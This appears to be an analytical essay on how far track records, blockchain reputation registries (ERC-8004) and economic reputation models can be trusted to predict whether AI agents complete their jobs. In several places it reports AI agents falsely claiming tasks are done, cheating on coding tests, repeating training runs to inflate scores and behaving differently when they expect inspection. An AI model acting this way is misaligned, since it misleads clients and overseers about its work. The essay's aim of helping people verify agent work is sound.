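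More small repairs would only improve the estimate of how often the agent fails on small parts. For a 90% chance of finishing 100 independent parts, the agent must fail on no more than about 0.1% of them, and it would take roughly 2,850 clean repairs to show that. The company would still know nothing about the problems that appear only in large jobs. A few completed migrations of similar size would be more relevant evidence, though even after ten clean ones, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26%.

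An overall average can hide the same problem. If an agent completed 990 small jobs and falsely claimed to have completed ten large ones, its seller could accurately advertise a 99% success rate.

### Rare and expensive failures

A success rate counts a misspelled label and a deleted database as equal failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how a similar loss of detail affects safety assessments. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous maneuver go ahead. They found that when a log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

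Suppose an agent charges $20 a job and, on average, destroys data worth $50,000 once in every 2,000 jobs. The expected loss is $25 a job, more than the fee. But 61% of agents with this fault would complete their first 1,000 jobs without destroying anything. The client can allow for this by multiplying the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by the cost of a failure. After 1,000 clean jobs the bound is 0.3%, so the record is consistent with an expected loss of up to $150 a job. If the worst possible mistake cost $10, that figure would be 3 cents.

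### A new version under the old name

A human contractor changes slowly, but a provider can replace an agent's model overnight while keeping its name and track record. The provider can also rewrite the agent's instructions or give it new tools. In ImpossibleBench, changing only the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much of an old record survives a change of version. Let *p* be the old version's known failure rate and *c* the client's confidence that the new version is no worse. If the new version is no worse, its failure rate is at most *p*. If it is worse, nothing the client knows prevents it from failing every time. The worst-case expected failure rate is therefore

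> *cp* + (1 − *c*)

Suppose the old version failed 1% of the time, the client is 95% confident that the new one is no worse, and a worse version would fail on every job. The risk of failure on the next task is then about 6%. A perfect old version would only lower it to 5%, because almost all of the risk comes from doubt about the change. Few clients would expect a worse version to fail every time, but they would need evidence to assume anything milder. Newer versions can be worse in some respects, as Anthropic found when it tested Mythos 5.1 for honesty under pressure.

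Littlewood and colleagues also show that the old record can mislead a client who is certain that the new version is better. Suppose the client thought there was a 90% chance that the old version never failed and a 10% chance that it failed on half of its jobs. Ten clean tests would nearly rule out the bad case and reduce the expected failure rate to about 0.005%. Now suppose the developer has improved the bad case, so that the new version would fail on only 5% of jobs. A version that fails that rarely would often pass ten tests, so the expected failure rate after ten clean tests is about 0.3%. A client who reused its belief about the old version would underestimate the risk nearly sixtyfold.

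The old record still has some value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated safely through the winter and is about to drive in summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no more dangerous. With that confidence, 1,000 clean winter trials can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't show whether summer is as safe. Their calculation assumes the car's software stays the same, so the ratio doesn't apply directly to a new model version.

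### Behavior under inspection

Someone checked every job in the 300-job record, so if the agent could tell that a check was coming, the record shows only how it behaves when it expects one. Developers' own tests suggest that recent models' awareness of being tested affects their behavior in a substantial share of cases, but don't show how much it affects their claims that a task is done. If an agent does behave differently, even 30,000 clean jobs with visible checks place no limit on its failure rate when it expects no check. A client can reduce the problem by choosing at random which jobs to check after the agent has finished, and giving no sign beforehand.

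### The advantage of a very large record

A popular model could complete 30,000 repairs in a day. A person who completes three a week needs almost two years to reach 300 and about 190 years to reach 30,000. Developers can also run many test jobs at once, which was rarely possible with the systems that Butler and Finelli studied. Butler and Finelli accepted that even a one-in-a-billion failure target could be within reach for software that receives few inputs in normal use and takes little time to test. A model that isn't updated also doesn't get tired or lose interest, so its early jobs remain good evidence about its later ones as long as the work and the instructions stay the same.

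A very large record also partly solves the problem of unlike jobs, because the client can set aside the jobs that differ from the next one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule of three separately to patients of a particular age or sex. Similarly, a company could count only the current version's repairs to order databases of a similar size. If those made up 1% of a million clean jobs, there would be 10,000 of them, enough to support a claim of "below 0.03%".

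Measured differences between models are informative even when all of them look nearly perfect. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models school math problems made from templates, with the names and numbers varied. All the models answered more than 99.9% of the problems correctly. But on one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614% of the time, or about 250 and 610 wrong answers per million problems.

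Kim and colleagues estimate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million runs. They cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by testing mostly inputs that were likely to cause failures, then correcting for how rarely those inputs occur. This works only if the tester knows the normal mix of inputs, which is easy to know for a template and much harder for a company's repair jobs.

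### Copies that fail together

Kim and colleagues could save so many runs because failures were concentrated on a few inputs. That concentration is also the main weakness of a model's record. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Typically, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12, when the answer is 24. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer removed random slips but left these repeated mistakes. Another copy of the model would probably have made them too.

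Human contractors also share some mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. Copies of one model also have the same weights, so their mistakes should overlap even more.

Suppose 1,000 companies each give a copy of the agent one job a day. On one day in a thousand, something such as a new date format makes every copy fail. After 100 days without a failure, the provider has a record of 100,000 successful jobs, and the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 0.003%. The true rate is 0.1%, more than 30 times higher. Because the copies fail together, the record contains only 100 independent trials, one for each day, so the correct bound is 3%. An agent with this fault has a 90% chance of completing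 100 days without a failure.

Each company's average risk is the same as it would be if the copies failed independently, but the timing of losses is very different for the provider, or for an insurer covering all 1,000 companies. Independent failures would cause a bad repair at about one company a day, while the shared fault would cause none for years on average and then 1,000 on the same day.

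## Are the reputation records kept on AI agents accurate?

Clients who hire an unfamiliar agent can seldom recheck its past jobs, so they have to rely on a record that someone else keeps. That record may be wrong because people faked entries. It can also be wrong when everyone is honest, because clients can report only the failures they notice.

### How ERC-8004 works

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run small programs called smart contracts. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote the first draft of *ERC-8004*, a standard for contracts that help agents from different organizations find and assess one another. The contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and other blockchains now run copies.

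An agent's owner first adds it to the *identity registry*, which gives the agent a number and stores a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token the owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire an agent's ratings without having earned them.

After a job, a client can rate the agent in the *reputation registry*. The registry stores the rating as a number, along with two optional labels such as "uptime" and a record of whether the client has withdrawn the rating. The client can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check what the file contains.

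The *validation registry* is for independent checks. The agent's owner names a validator and points it to the inputs and outputs of a job, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. A validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof of how the agent ran it. Since the owner decides which jobs to submit, an agent with perfect results could still have done other jobs badly.

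Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, security should be proportional to the value at risk. Client ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would need validation. But so far, clients have had only the ratings. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry as running only on test networks, where nothing of value changes hands. 0G Labs (2026) deployed only the identity and reputation contracts when it brought the standard to its own blockchain. The main study of ERC-8004, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), still described validation as pending in its October revision.

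The rules on who may leave a rating have loosened. In the early drafts, an agent had to authorize a client before the client could rate it. Xiong and colleagues report that the live contract accepts a rating from any account except the agent's owner and authorized operators. An agent can no longer stop a critic from rating it, but its owner can open a second account and use it to give the agent good ratings.

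### Payment on an evaluator's word

A companion standard, ERC-8183, covers payment. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, describe a contract that holds the client's money in escrow until someone has judged the work. For the order database, the steps would be:

1. The company creates a job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The company and the agent agree on a price, and the company pays it into the contract.
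3. The agent submits a reference to its finished work.
4. The evaluator either approves the work, which pays the agent, or rejects it, which refunds the company. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, the company can reclaim its money.

Under *ERC-8183*, an evaluator has to approve the work before the agent is paid, which is a clear improvement on paying when the agent writes "Fixed". The quality of the check depends on the evaluator, which may be the client, a third party or a smart contract that runs a test. The standard has no way to dispute the verdict, and Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could approve or reject anything. A contributor to the standard's forum discussion suggests making evaluators put up money they can lose, and assigning them at random so that clients can't pick a friendly one.

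Crapis and colleagues recommend recording each approved job in ERC-8004 as a point in the agent's favor. That would tie ratings to real jobs, but a client who acts as its own evaluator may approve the work after reading only the agent's message. A job that the agent wrongly reported as done would then enter the record as completed and paid.

Another proposal relies even less on checking. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026), a draft from one vendor, describes a "passport" that agents could carry between marketplaces. A session counts as successful if its status is COMPLETED, even if nobody examined the result. An agent with a cryptographic key reaches the second-highest trust tier after 50 sessions, including failed ones, and later failures don't automatically lower its tier. The top tier requires 200 sessions and a manual review by the platform, and verification of the agent's work then becomes optional.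 Stone says nobody can inflate these records because platforms can't delete sessions from the log. This prevents people from hiding recorded failures, but they could still log a failure as a success.

### What the ERC-8004 ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch of ERC-8004 to May 13, 2026. The table shows their main results.

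| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
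| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations did not correspond to a usable agent. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description. Some of this is innocent, since a platform may register identities in bulk and hand them to users later. A declared service may not work either. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a live count by a data company, reports that 369 of 2,520 agent hosts responded successfully to a test on December 2, 2026.

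The ratings also measure different things. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, more than 700 "ratings" were revenue figures, typically about $1,600. The standard allows this so that developers can record whatever is useful to them, but the average of a quality score and a sales figure is meaningless. Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Nearly all the BNB scores were between 90 and 100, a range so narrow that it limits any correlation and makes the scores nearly useless for choosing between agents.

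Reviewers rarely offered evidence that they had used the agent. Only 6.2% of those on Base had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a common system for paying agents over the web. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid another way, so this doesn't prove that their ratings were fake.

### The price of a good score

The contract can summarize an agent's ratings as a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target *t*. The rating it takes is

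> (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The contract would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would reduce the agent's score to zero.

Limiting ratings to 100 prevents this attack, but not a slower one. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to *t* is then

> *n*(*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 would need ten more, all perfect, to raise its average to 90, and these would cost less than three cents in total on Base. The median agent needed only one perfect rating, which is why the median costs in the table are so low.

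These prices assume that the client averages everyone's ratings. The designers of ERC-8004 warned against this, and the live contract makes clients list the reviewers to include. A client that counts only reviewers it trusts is safe from strangers' ratings. But few clients know any of the reviewers, and the services that the designers expected to rate reviewers had not emerged when Xiong and colleagues wrote.

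### Which reviewers look fake

*Sybil identities* are accounts that one party runs to look like many independent participants. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account. An account needs a little of the blockchain's currency before it can post a rating, so someone who opens 50 accounts has to fund all 50. The researchers flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

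On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded by one source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three-quarters of all ratings on the chain. These ratings are unlikely to be the independent opinions of 20 customers.

The method can also flag innocent people. It ignores money from smart contracts, but a currency exchange can pay its customers from an ordinary account, which would make them appear to share a funder. Users of a marketplace that gives each new user a small starting balance would also appear to share one. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) sensibly calls the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns.

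The funding rule used by Xiong and colleagues also misses some cases. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. Xiong and colleagues found this group through a separate analysis, because their rule excludes smart contracts. The rule would also miss an operator who funded every account from a different source.

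A shared funder isn't enough to establish why accounts left their ratings. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Someone trying to promote an agent would not normally give it a below-average score, so some of these accounts may belong to automated rating services. There was also little money to steal, since the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70 in total. That is still 259 times the cost of manipulating a score, but Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money as a result.

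The ratings may contain some real information. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found, using Ethereum data up to June 2026, that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations. But activity is weak evidence of good work, because an operator can generate it artificially.

Later figures suggest the ratings still come from very few sources. In December 2026, ASPERN counted 912,753 ratings, and ten accounts had written 34% of them. About 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer, so even a perfect method of combining opinions would have only one to use for each of those agents.

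### Inflation without fraud

Suppose every reviewer is a real client who rates honestly. An agent completes 70 of 100 jobs and falsely claims to have completed the other 30. Clients notice and report 15 of those failures but rate the other 15 as successes, so the agent's record shows 85 successes.

In general, if *s* is the true success rate and *d* is the share of failures that clients notice, the record shows a success rate of

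> 1 − *d*(1 − *s*)

More ratings don't correct this error. After a million jobs the agent's record would still show 85%, only with more apparent precision.

The error also favors agents that hide their failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and admits every failure has a displayed success rate of 80%. It looks worse than the first agent, although it does better work. Clients who choose by rating would hire the worse agent, and developers who want good ratings would have a reason to make failures harder to see.

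Missing ratings can inflate the record further. If half of the clients who notice a failure don't rate the agent, the record has 85 positive ratings and seven or eight negative ones, and the agent appears to succeed about 92% of the time.

Reputation records in human marketplaces can also be inaccurate. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis found that the average eBay seller had more than 99% positive feedback, partly because dissatisfied buyers often said nothing. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by its number of sales, so that silence counts against the seller. In an experiment on eBay, buyers whose search results favored sellers with a higher ratio were more likely to buy on the site again.

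People also give good ratings out of kindness. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that public ratings on an online labor marketplace rose over the years by more than improvements in the work could explain. Employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. They were more critical in private feedback, but those scores also began to rise once the marketplace showed summaries of them to other employers.

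Some of these problems may matter less for AI agents. Clients probably feel less sympathy for software, and a client that is itself an agent could rate every job automatically, so none would go unrated. Neither change helps with failures that the client doesn't notice. The only remedy for those is to check a sample of the jobs that clients rated as successes. If the checks show that clients notice half of all failures, a displayed failure rate of 15% implies a true rate of 30%.

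### Tying ratings to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the contract accept a rating only from someone who can prove a payment or a completed task. That would stop strangers from rating agents they have never used, but an owner could still hire their own agent through a second account and get the money back, minus any marketplace fee. If the fee were 5%, a fake $1 job would cost the owner five cents.

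A payment cited as evidence also has to match the rating. On Base, 669 ratings cited a payment code. The payments were real, but 668 of them had gone into one marketplace's shared escrow account, so they didn't identify the agent that did the work. The funding test flagged the accounts behind 92.6% of ratings with a payment proof, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Operators may have been paying their own agents, or the marketplace may have funded its users' accounts, making real customers look like Sybils.

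### Weighting the reviewers

A contract could also give some ratings less weight. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median instead of the average, limiting how much each reviewer can contribute (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times), and treating accounts with a common funder as one reviewer. These measures would make manipulation more expensive, but the last would also give less weight to honest reviewers who share a funder.

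Counting ratings is a poor substitute for identifying reviewers. A proposal called *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight to an agent with 1,024 or more. Writing 1,024 ratings on Base would cost less than $3 at the median price, so the weighting would penalize honest newcomers more than determined cheats. The proposal also includes lasting penalties for misconduct, but these would be less useful because owners can abandon a penalized identity and register a new one.

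### Limiting the loss

Zhang and colleagues accept that fake accounts will exist and try to limit how much money clients can lose to them. In their system, AgentValve, each account extends trust links to particular other accounts, and each link has a limited capacity. A client can pay an agent only if a chain of these links connects them and has enough unused capacity for the payment.

Suppose honest accounts have extended two links of $10 each to a fraudster's accounts. Every payment from an honest client to the fraudster has to use one of those links, so honest clients can have at most $20 at risk at any time. Creating 10,000 more accounts that all trust one another would not change that limit.

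In AgentValve, a payment reserves capacity along its route. The capacity becomes available again if the client is satisfied or neutral, but is permanently lost if the client complains. A fraudster could therefore use up honest agents' capacity by hiring them and then complaining. AgentValve makes this expensive by limiting the length of each route and requiring the fraudster to pay honest agents before it can do this damage.

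Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is affordable for a $20 repair but not for a job worth a few cents. The system also needs an initial group of accounts that everyone can assume are honest.

AgentValve still depends on clients noticing failures. If the repair agent leaves the duplicates in place and the company believes its report, the company will give positive feedback and free the capacity for the agent's next client. The limit also applies only to payments, so an agent that may receive no more than $20 could still delete a database worth $50,000.

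## Does the fear of losing a reputation keep an agent honest?

A reputation that predicts the next job poorly could still be useful if the fear of losing it kept people honest. Economists who modeled when this happens assumed that sellers choose how carefully to work, expect to still be in business next month and want to earn money. An AI agent's *operator*, the person or company that runs it and collects its fees, fits this description fairly well, but the language model that does the work may not fit it at all.

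### Honesty has to pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when firms would keep their promises if no court could enforce them. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but a cheated buyer tells everyone else, and nobody trusts that firm again. This threat prevents cheating only if the price includes a continuing profit whose present value is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work, an honest firm earns no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

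Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived a simple formula for the price. A seller does one job per period at price *p*. Good work costs the seller *c*, the worst work it could pass off as good costs *c*₀, and *r* is the interest rate per period. A seller that cheats once and leaves the market earns *p* − *c*₀. One that stays honest forever earns *p* − *c* in every period, starting now. Honesty pays when

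> (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/*r* ≥ *p* − *c*₀, or equivalently *p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

Suppose an operator sells one database repair a month. A careful repair costs $12 in computing and testing, while a quick attempt reported as "Fixed" costs $2. If the interest rate is 1% a month, any price of at least $12.10 makes honesty worthwhile. Ten cents above cost is enough to deter the operator from cheating to save $10, because a cheat loses that ten cents on every future job. This is the best case for relying on reputation, since it costs clients very little and nobody has to inspect the work before paying.

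The ten-cent figure is calculated on the assumption that clients always discover a false claim within a month. If discovery took a year, the extra would be $1.27 under Shapiro's formula. If clients noticed only one false claim in ten, it would be $1.

A cheat may also take on extra work before other customers find out. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5% per period, a high enough price can still deter cheating as long as the cheat can't expand its output by more than about 20 times. A factory would struggle to expand that much, but an operator can start thousands of copies of an agent in a day, so a shortage of customers may be all that keeps it within the limit.

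Competition also limits what a reputation can deter. In Shapiro's market, new sellers enter until a good name is worth only what it cost to build, which is $10.10 in this example. That is just enough to stop the operator from skimping on an ordinary repair, but not on an unusually large job where skimping would save $200. The operator also risks the same $10.10 whether a false "Fixed" costs the client $20 or $50,000.

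Basic checks make reputation cheaper to rely on. If a query catches any agent that does almost nothing, and the cheapest repair that passes costs $8, the extra pay needed to deter cheating falls from ten cents to four. Shapiro makes the same argument for minimum quality standards, though these also exclude buyers who would have accepted lower quality.

### New names and second-hand names

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm they are dealing with and that an exposed cheat can't return under another name. The second assumption is often false even in ordinary trades. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that plumbing firms with complaint records one standard deviation worse than average were more than twice as likely to change their names. An operator on an open registry such as ERC-8004 can replace an agent's identity far more easily than a plumbing firm can change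 its name, because the firm still has a van and a local phone number.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that reputation can survive free name changes if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record. In the repair example, a newcomer would have to sell its first careful repair for $2 and lose $10. A cheat that returned under a new name would also lose $10, which would cancel out what it had saved.

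Honest newcomers pay the same dues. In Friedman and Resnick's model, strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. The group could welcome newcomers without dues and stop cooperating after any cheating, but this would work only if nobody made mistakes, since a single one would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no arrangement works much better than charging dues. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced in each period, the dues waste about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced.

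An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats might keep out poor honest sellers. A bond avoids some of this problem, since honest sellers get their money back, but someone has to decide when a seller forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. A trusted issuer checks who is applying, then signs the identifier without seeing it, so the person can trade anonymously but can't start again under a new one. An AI agent's identifier would have to belong to its operator, because anyone can copy software.

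A seller can also get a good name by buying one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which clients can't see when a name has been sold. Names become valuable assets in this market, but there is no stable outcome in which only good sellers buy good names.

A seller about to retire has no future business to protect, but being able to sell its name may give it a reason to stay honest until the sale. Economists disagree about whether trade in names makes the market better overall. Filipovich (2000) found in several models that it did not improve results for buyers and could make them worse.

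Publishing each sale may not solve the problem. Transfers on a public blockchain are already visible, but Hakenes and Peitz (2004) describe a market where reputations keep their value even though customers can see the change of owner, because customers correctly expect the new owner to be good too. A client hiring an agent should check whether the new operator is also good, since it may have changed the model, the instructions or the amount of testing.

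### Small lapses in a long record

A reputation can also fade while its owner keeps the same name. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a seller whose buyers see results but not effort. Because results depend partly on chance, one bad result is only weak evidence of careless work.

Suppose careful repairs fail 5% of the time and careless ones 20%. After one failure, a client who thought the operator equally likely to be careful or careless will put the chance that it is careful at 20%. A client who began 99.9% sure that it was careful will still be 99.6% sure. An operator with an excellent reputation loses almost nothing by cutting corners once, and the same is true the next time. But if it keeps cutting corners, the failures add up and clients eventually learn that it is careless. Cripps and colleagues prove that, under these conditions,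 a seller can't permanently keep a reputation for care that it would not take in a one-off sale.

The result does not establish how long this takes, and a patient seller may benefit from its good name for years first. It also depends on buyers seeing conduct imperfectly. If they could see every lapse, a single lapse would expose the seller, and the threat of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. A check that caught every false completion claim would put an operator in the same position as those buyers.

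Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of doubt, such as the possibility that a seller's character will change. Updates to an AI model could create this doubt. An update makes the old track record less informative, but it also gives clients a reason to watch the next few results closely, so a lapse then harms the operator more.

### The temptation to cash in

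*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a model designed with AI agents in mind. In each period, the agent chooses whether to work honestly or to take what it can and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The table lists the model's main quantities, with example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Reputation level: how good the ratings are, from 0 to 1 | |
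| *M* | Maturity: how much evidence supports the ratings, with recent activity counting most | |
| *v*(*F*, *M*) | Value of the business clients entrust to the agent, which grows with *F* and *M* | 1 |
| *θ* | Share of that value the agent can take by cheating | 0.5 |
| *f* | Share it earns in fees by working honestly | 0.05 |
| *κ*ˢ | Stake it loses if it cheats, as a share of *v* | 0 or 0.4 |
| *a* | Cost of tying up each dollar of stake | 0.02 |
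| *κ*ᴿ | Fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating | 0.1 |

Gatta and colleagues mainly describe theft, such as an agent that disappears with its clients' funds. The model also roughly fits an operator that takes payment for repairs and doesn't do them. Here, *v* is the money clients pay and *θ* is the share the operator keeps if it skips the work.

Cheating earns (*θ* − *κ*ˢ)*v* − *κ*ᴿ this period. Honest work earns *fv* minus the cost of tying up the stake, *aκ*ˢ*v*. Subtracting the second from the first shows that cheating pays better this period if

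> [*θ* − *f* − *κ*ˢ(1 − *a*)]*v* − *κ*ᴿ > 0

Without a stake, the example gives (0.5 − 0.05) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.35, so cheating is clearly more profitable. A 40% stake reduces the result to 0.45 − 0.392 − 0.1, or about −0.04, which makes honesty slightly more profitable. If the agent's business then doubles to *v* = 2, the result rises to about 0.02 and cheating is again more profitable, because the stake grows with the business but the cost of starting again doesn't.

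The formula leaves out the cost of good work, and that cost makes cheating more attractive. If good work cost more than 0.04 in the staked example, cheating would again pay better this period. The formula also leaves out future income, which usually favors honesty and often matters much more.

Let *β* be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Gatta and colleagues derive simple formulas for the case where a single period barely changes a reputation. Honest work is then worth about *fv* ÷ (1 − *β*), the present value of earning the fees forever. If there is no stake and a new identity earns almost nothing, cheating is worth *θv* − *κ*ᴿ. The table compares the two values for the same agent with different amounts of business.

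| Business, *v* | Value of cheating | Value of honesty, *β* = 0.8 | Value of honesty, *β* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The patient agent (*β* = 0.95) always does better by staying honest, even though the one-period formula favored cheating by 0.35. Its reason to be honest gets stronger as its business grows. The impatient agent does better by staying honest only while its business is below 0.4. Above that, it gains more by cheating, and the gain increases as its reputation brings in more clients.

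A better reputation increases both the future fees an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it can take today. With no stake, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation if *θ* is greater than *f* ÷ (1 − *β*) and falls if *θ* is smaller. So a client who relies on reputation alone may give an impatient operator more to steal as its ratings improve.

In the model, *β* is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, which favors busy agents. But an operator that plans to close next month, or expects a competitor's new model to take its customers, should have a low *β* however busy it is.

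### What stakes and restarts change

In the same slow-changing case, a larger stake never makes an honest agent start cheating, as long as tying up the stake costs less than the agent earns in fees. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. In one set of runs, with *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and *β* = 0.9, raising the stake in steps to 30% eventually made cheating unprofitable at every combination of rating and maturity.

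Stakes can also make honest agents less careful. An agent that has to tie up more money earns less from each extra client, so it has less reason to improve its ratings. Gatta and colleagues prove this for agents that always stay honest. They also find that such an agent makes more effort as its record matures, but less as its rating rises, because further improvement brings in less extra business. A client who hires the top-rated agent may therefore be choosing one with little to gain from trying harder.

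Cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent kept part of its reputation afterwards than when it had to start again from nothing. This is compatible with Friedman and Resnick's concern about new names. Starting again is a severe punishment if it really destroys the record and newcomers earn little, but an operator that can choose will keep the old name while it is still worth something and then take a new one.

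For completion claims, the model's largest omission is that cheating can go undetected. In the model, an agent that cheats always loses its stake and damages its reputation, but a false "Fixed" that nobody notices has neither consequence. If only half of the false claims were detected, the 40% stake would no longer deter cheating in the one-period example, and cheating would yield about 0.21 more than honesty. Deterrence therefore depends on how often someone checks as well as on the size of the penalty.

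### Who has something to lose?

In these models, the same seller does the work, receives the money and suffers the loss. With an AI agent, these roles are usually separate. The language model writes "Fixed", but it receives no income and may not remember the job afterwards. The operator collects the fee, posts any stake and can lose customers. The model's developer loses sales if enough operators switch to another model.

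A bond can influence the model during a job only if the model's instructions mention it. An operator could tell the model that false reports will cost money. This might help, since changing a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model cheats on coding tests. But any benefit would come from the wording, so the same sentence could work just as well without a bond.

The threat of losing money can therefore influence the agent only through its operator or developer. An operator could, for example, limit the agent to jobs it handles well or stop it from declaring its own work finished. Gatta and colleagues worry that an operator with no verified identity can escape most of the consequences by abandoning the agent's name. The client would then bear the loss.

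Shared models can also weaken the incentive to protect a reputation. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, bad work reduces the whole industry's sales, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. Suppose a hundred operators sell repair agents that run on the same model. If clients blame the model for every failure, an operator that skips testing saves money and shares the damage with the other 99. But if clients blame only the operators, the model's developer has less reason to fix its faults.

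### Errors that nobody chose

A penalty can deter only behavior that someone can choose to change. It can't make an agent more capable, just as the fear of losing diners can't make a chef more talented.

Many false completion claims look like honest mistakes. The coding agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository showed no sign of trying to deceive anyone, and a larger penalty would not have helped it notice the error. Other cases look more deliberate, such as the two models that repeated training runs to get better scores. A rating records both kinds of false report the same way, so clients can't easily tell how much of an agent's failure rate a penalty could reduce.

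But an error by the model can result from a choice by the operator. A factory doesn't intend any particular part to be faulty, yet it decides how much to spend on inspection. The operator in the first example makes a similar decision when it chooses between the $12 repair with testing and the $2 attempt. Fear of losing customers can make it choose the tested repair, which will prevent some honest mistakes as well as some dishonest reports. But that fear gives the operator little reason to look for mistakes that clients will never discover.

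### Developers can retrain

Developers have a stronger incentive than most operators. The large ones are well known and can't easily return under a new name, so they are much closer to the firms Klein and Leffler had in mind. They also expect to sell models for years. If customers choose models for their reliability, a developer can lose far more from a reputation for false reports than any single repair agent could. A developer can also change the behavior of every copy by retraining the model.

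On Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 wrote far fewer dishonest code summaries than the older Sonnet 4.6. The comparison shows that a developer can make a model more honest through retraining, at least on some tasks, even if the model fears nothing. It doesn't show that competition caused the improvement.

This discipline is slow, however. A developer has to learn of a fault, train a new version and persuade operators to adopt it, and a popular model may complete many thousands of jobs in the meantime. Customers also complain about only some of the faults that need fixing, and training a model to avoid complaints may only teach it to hide its failures better.

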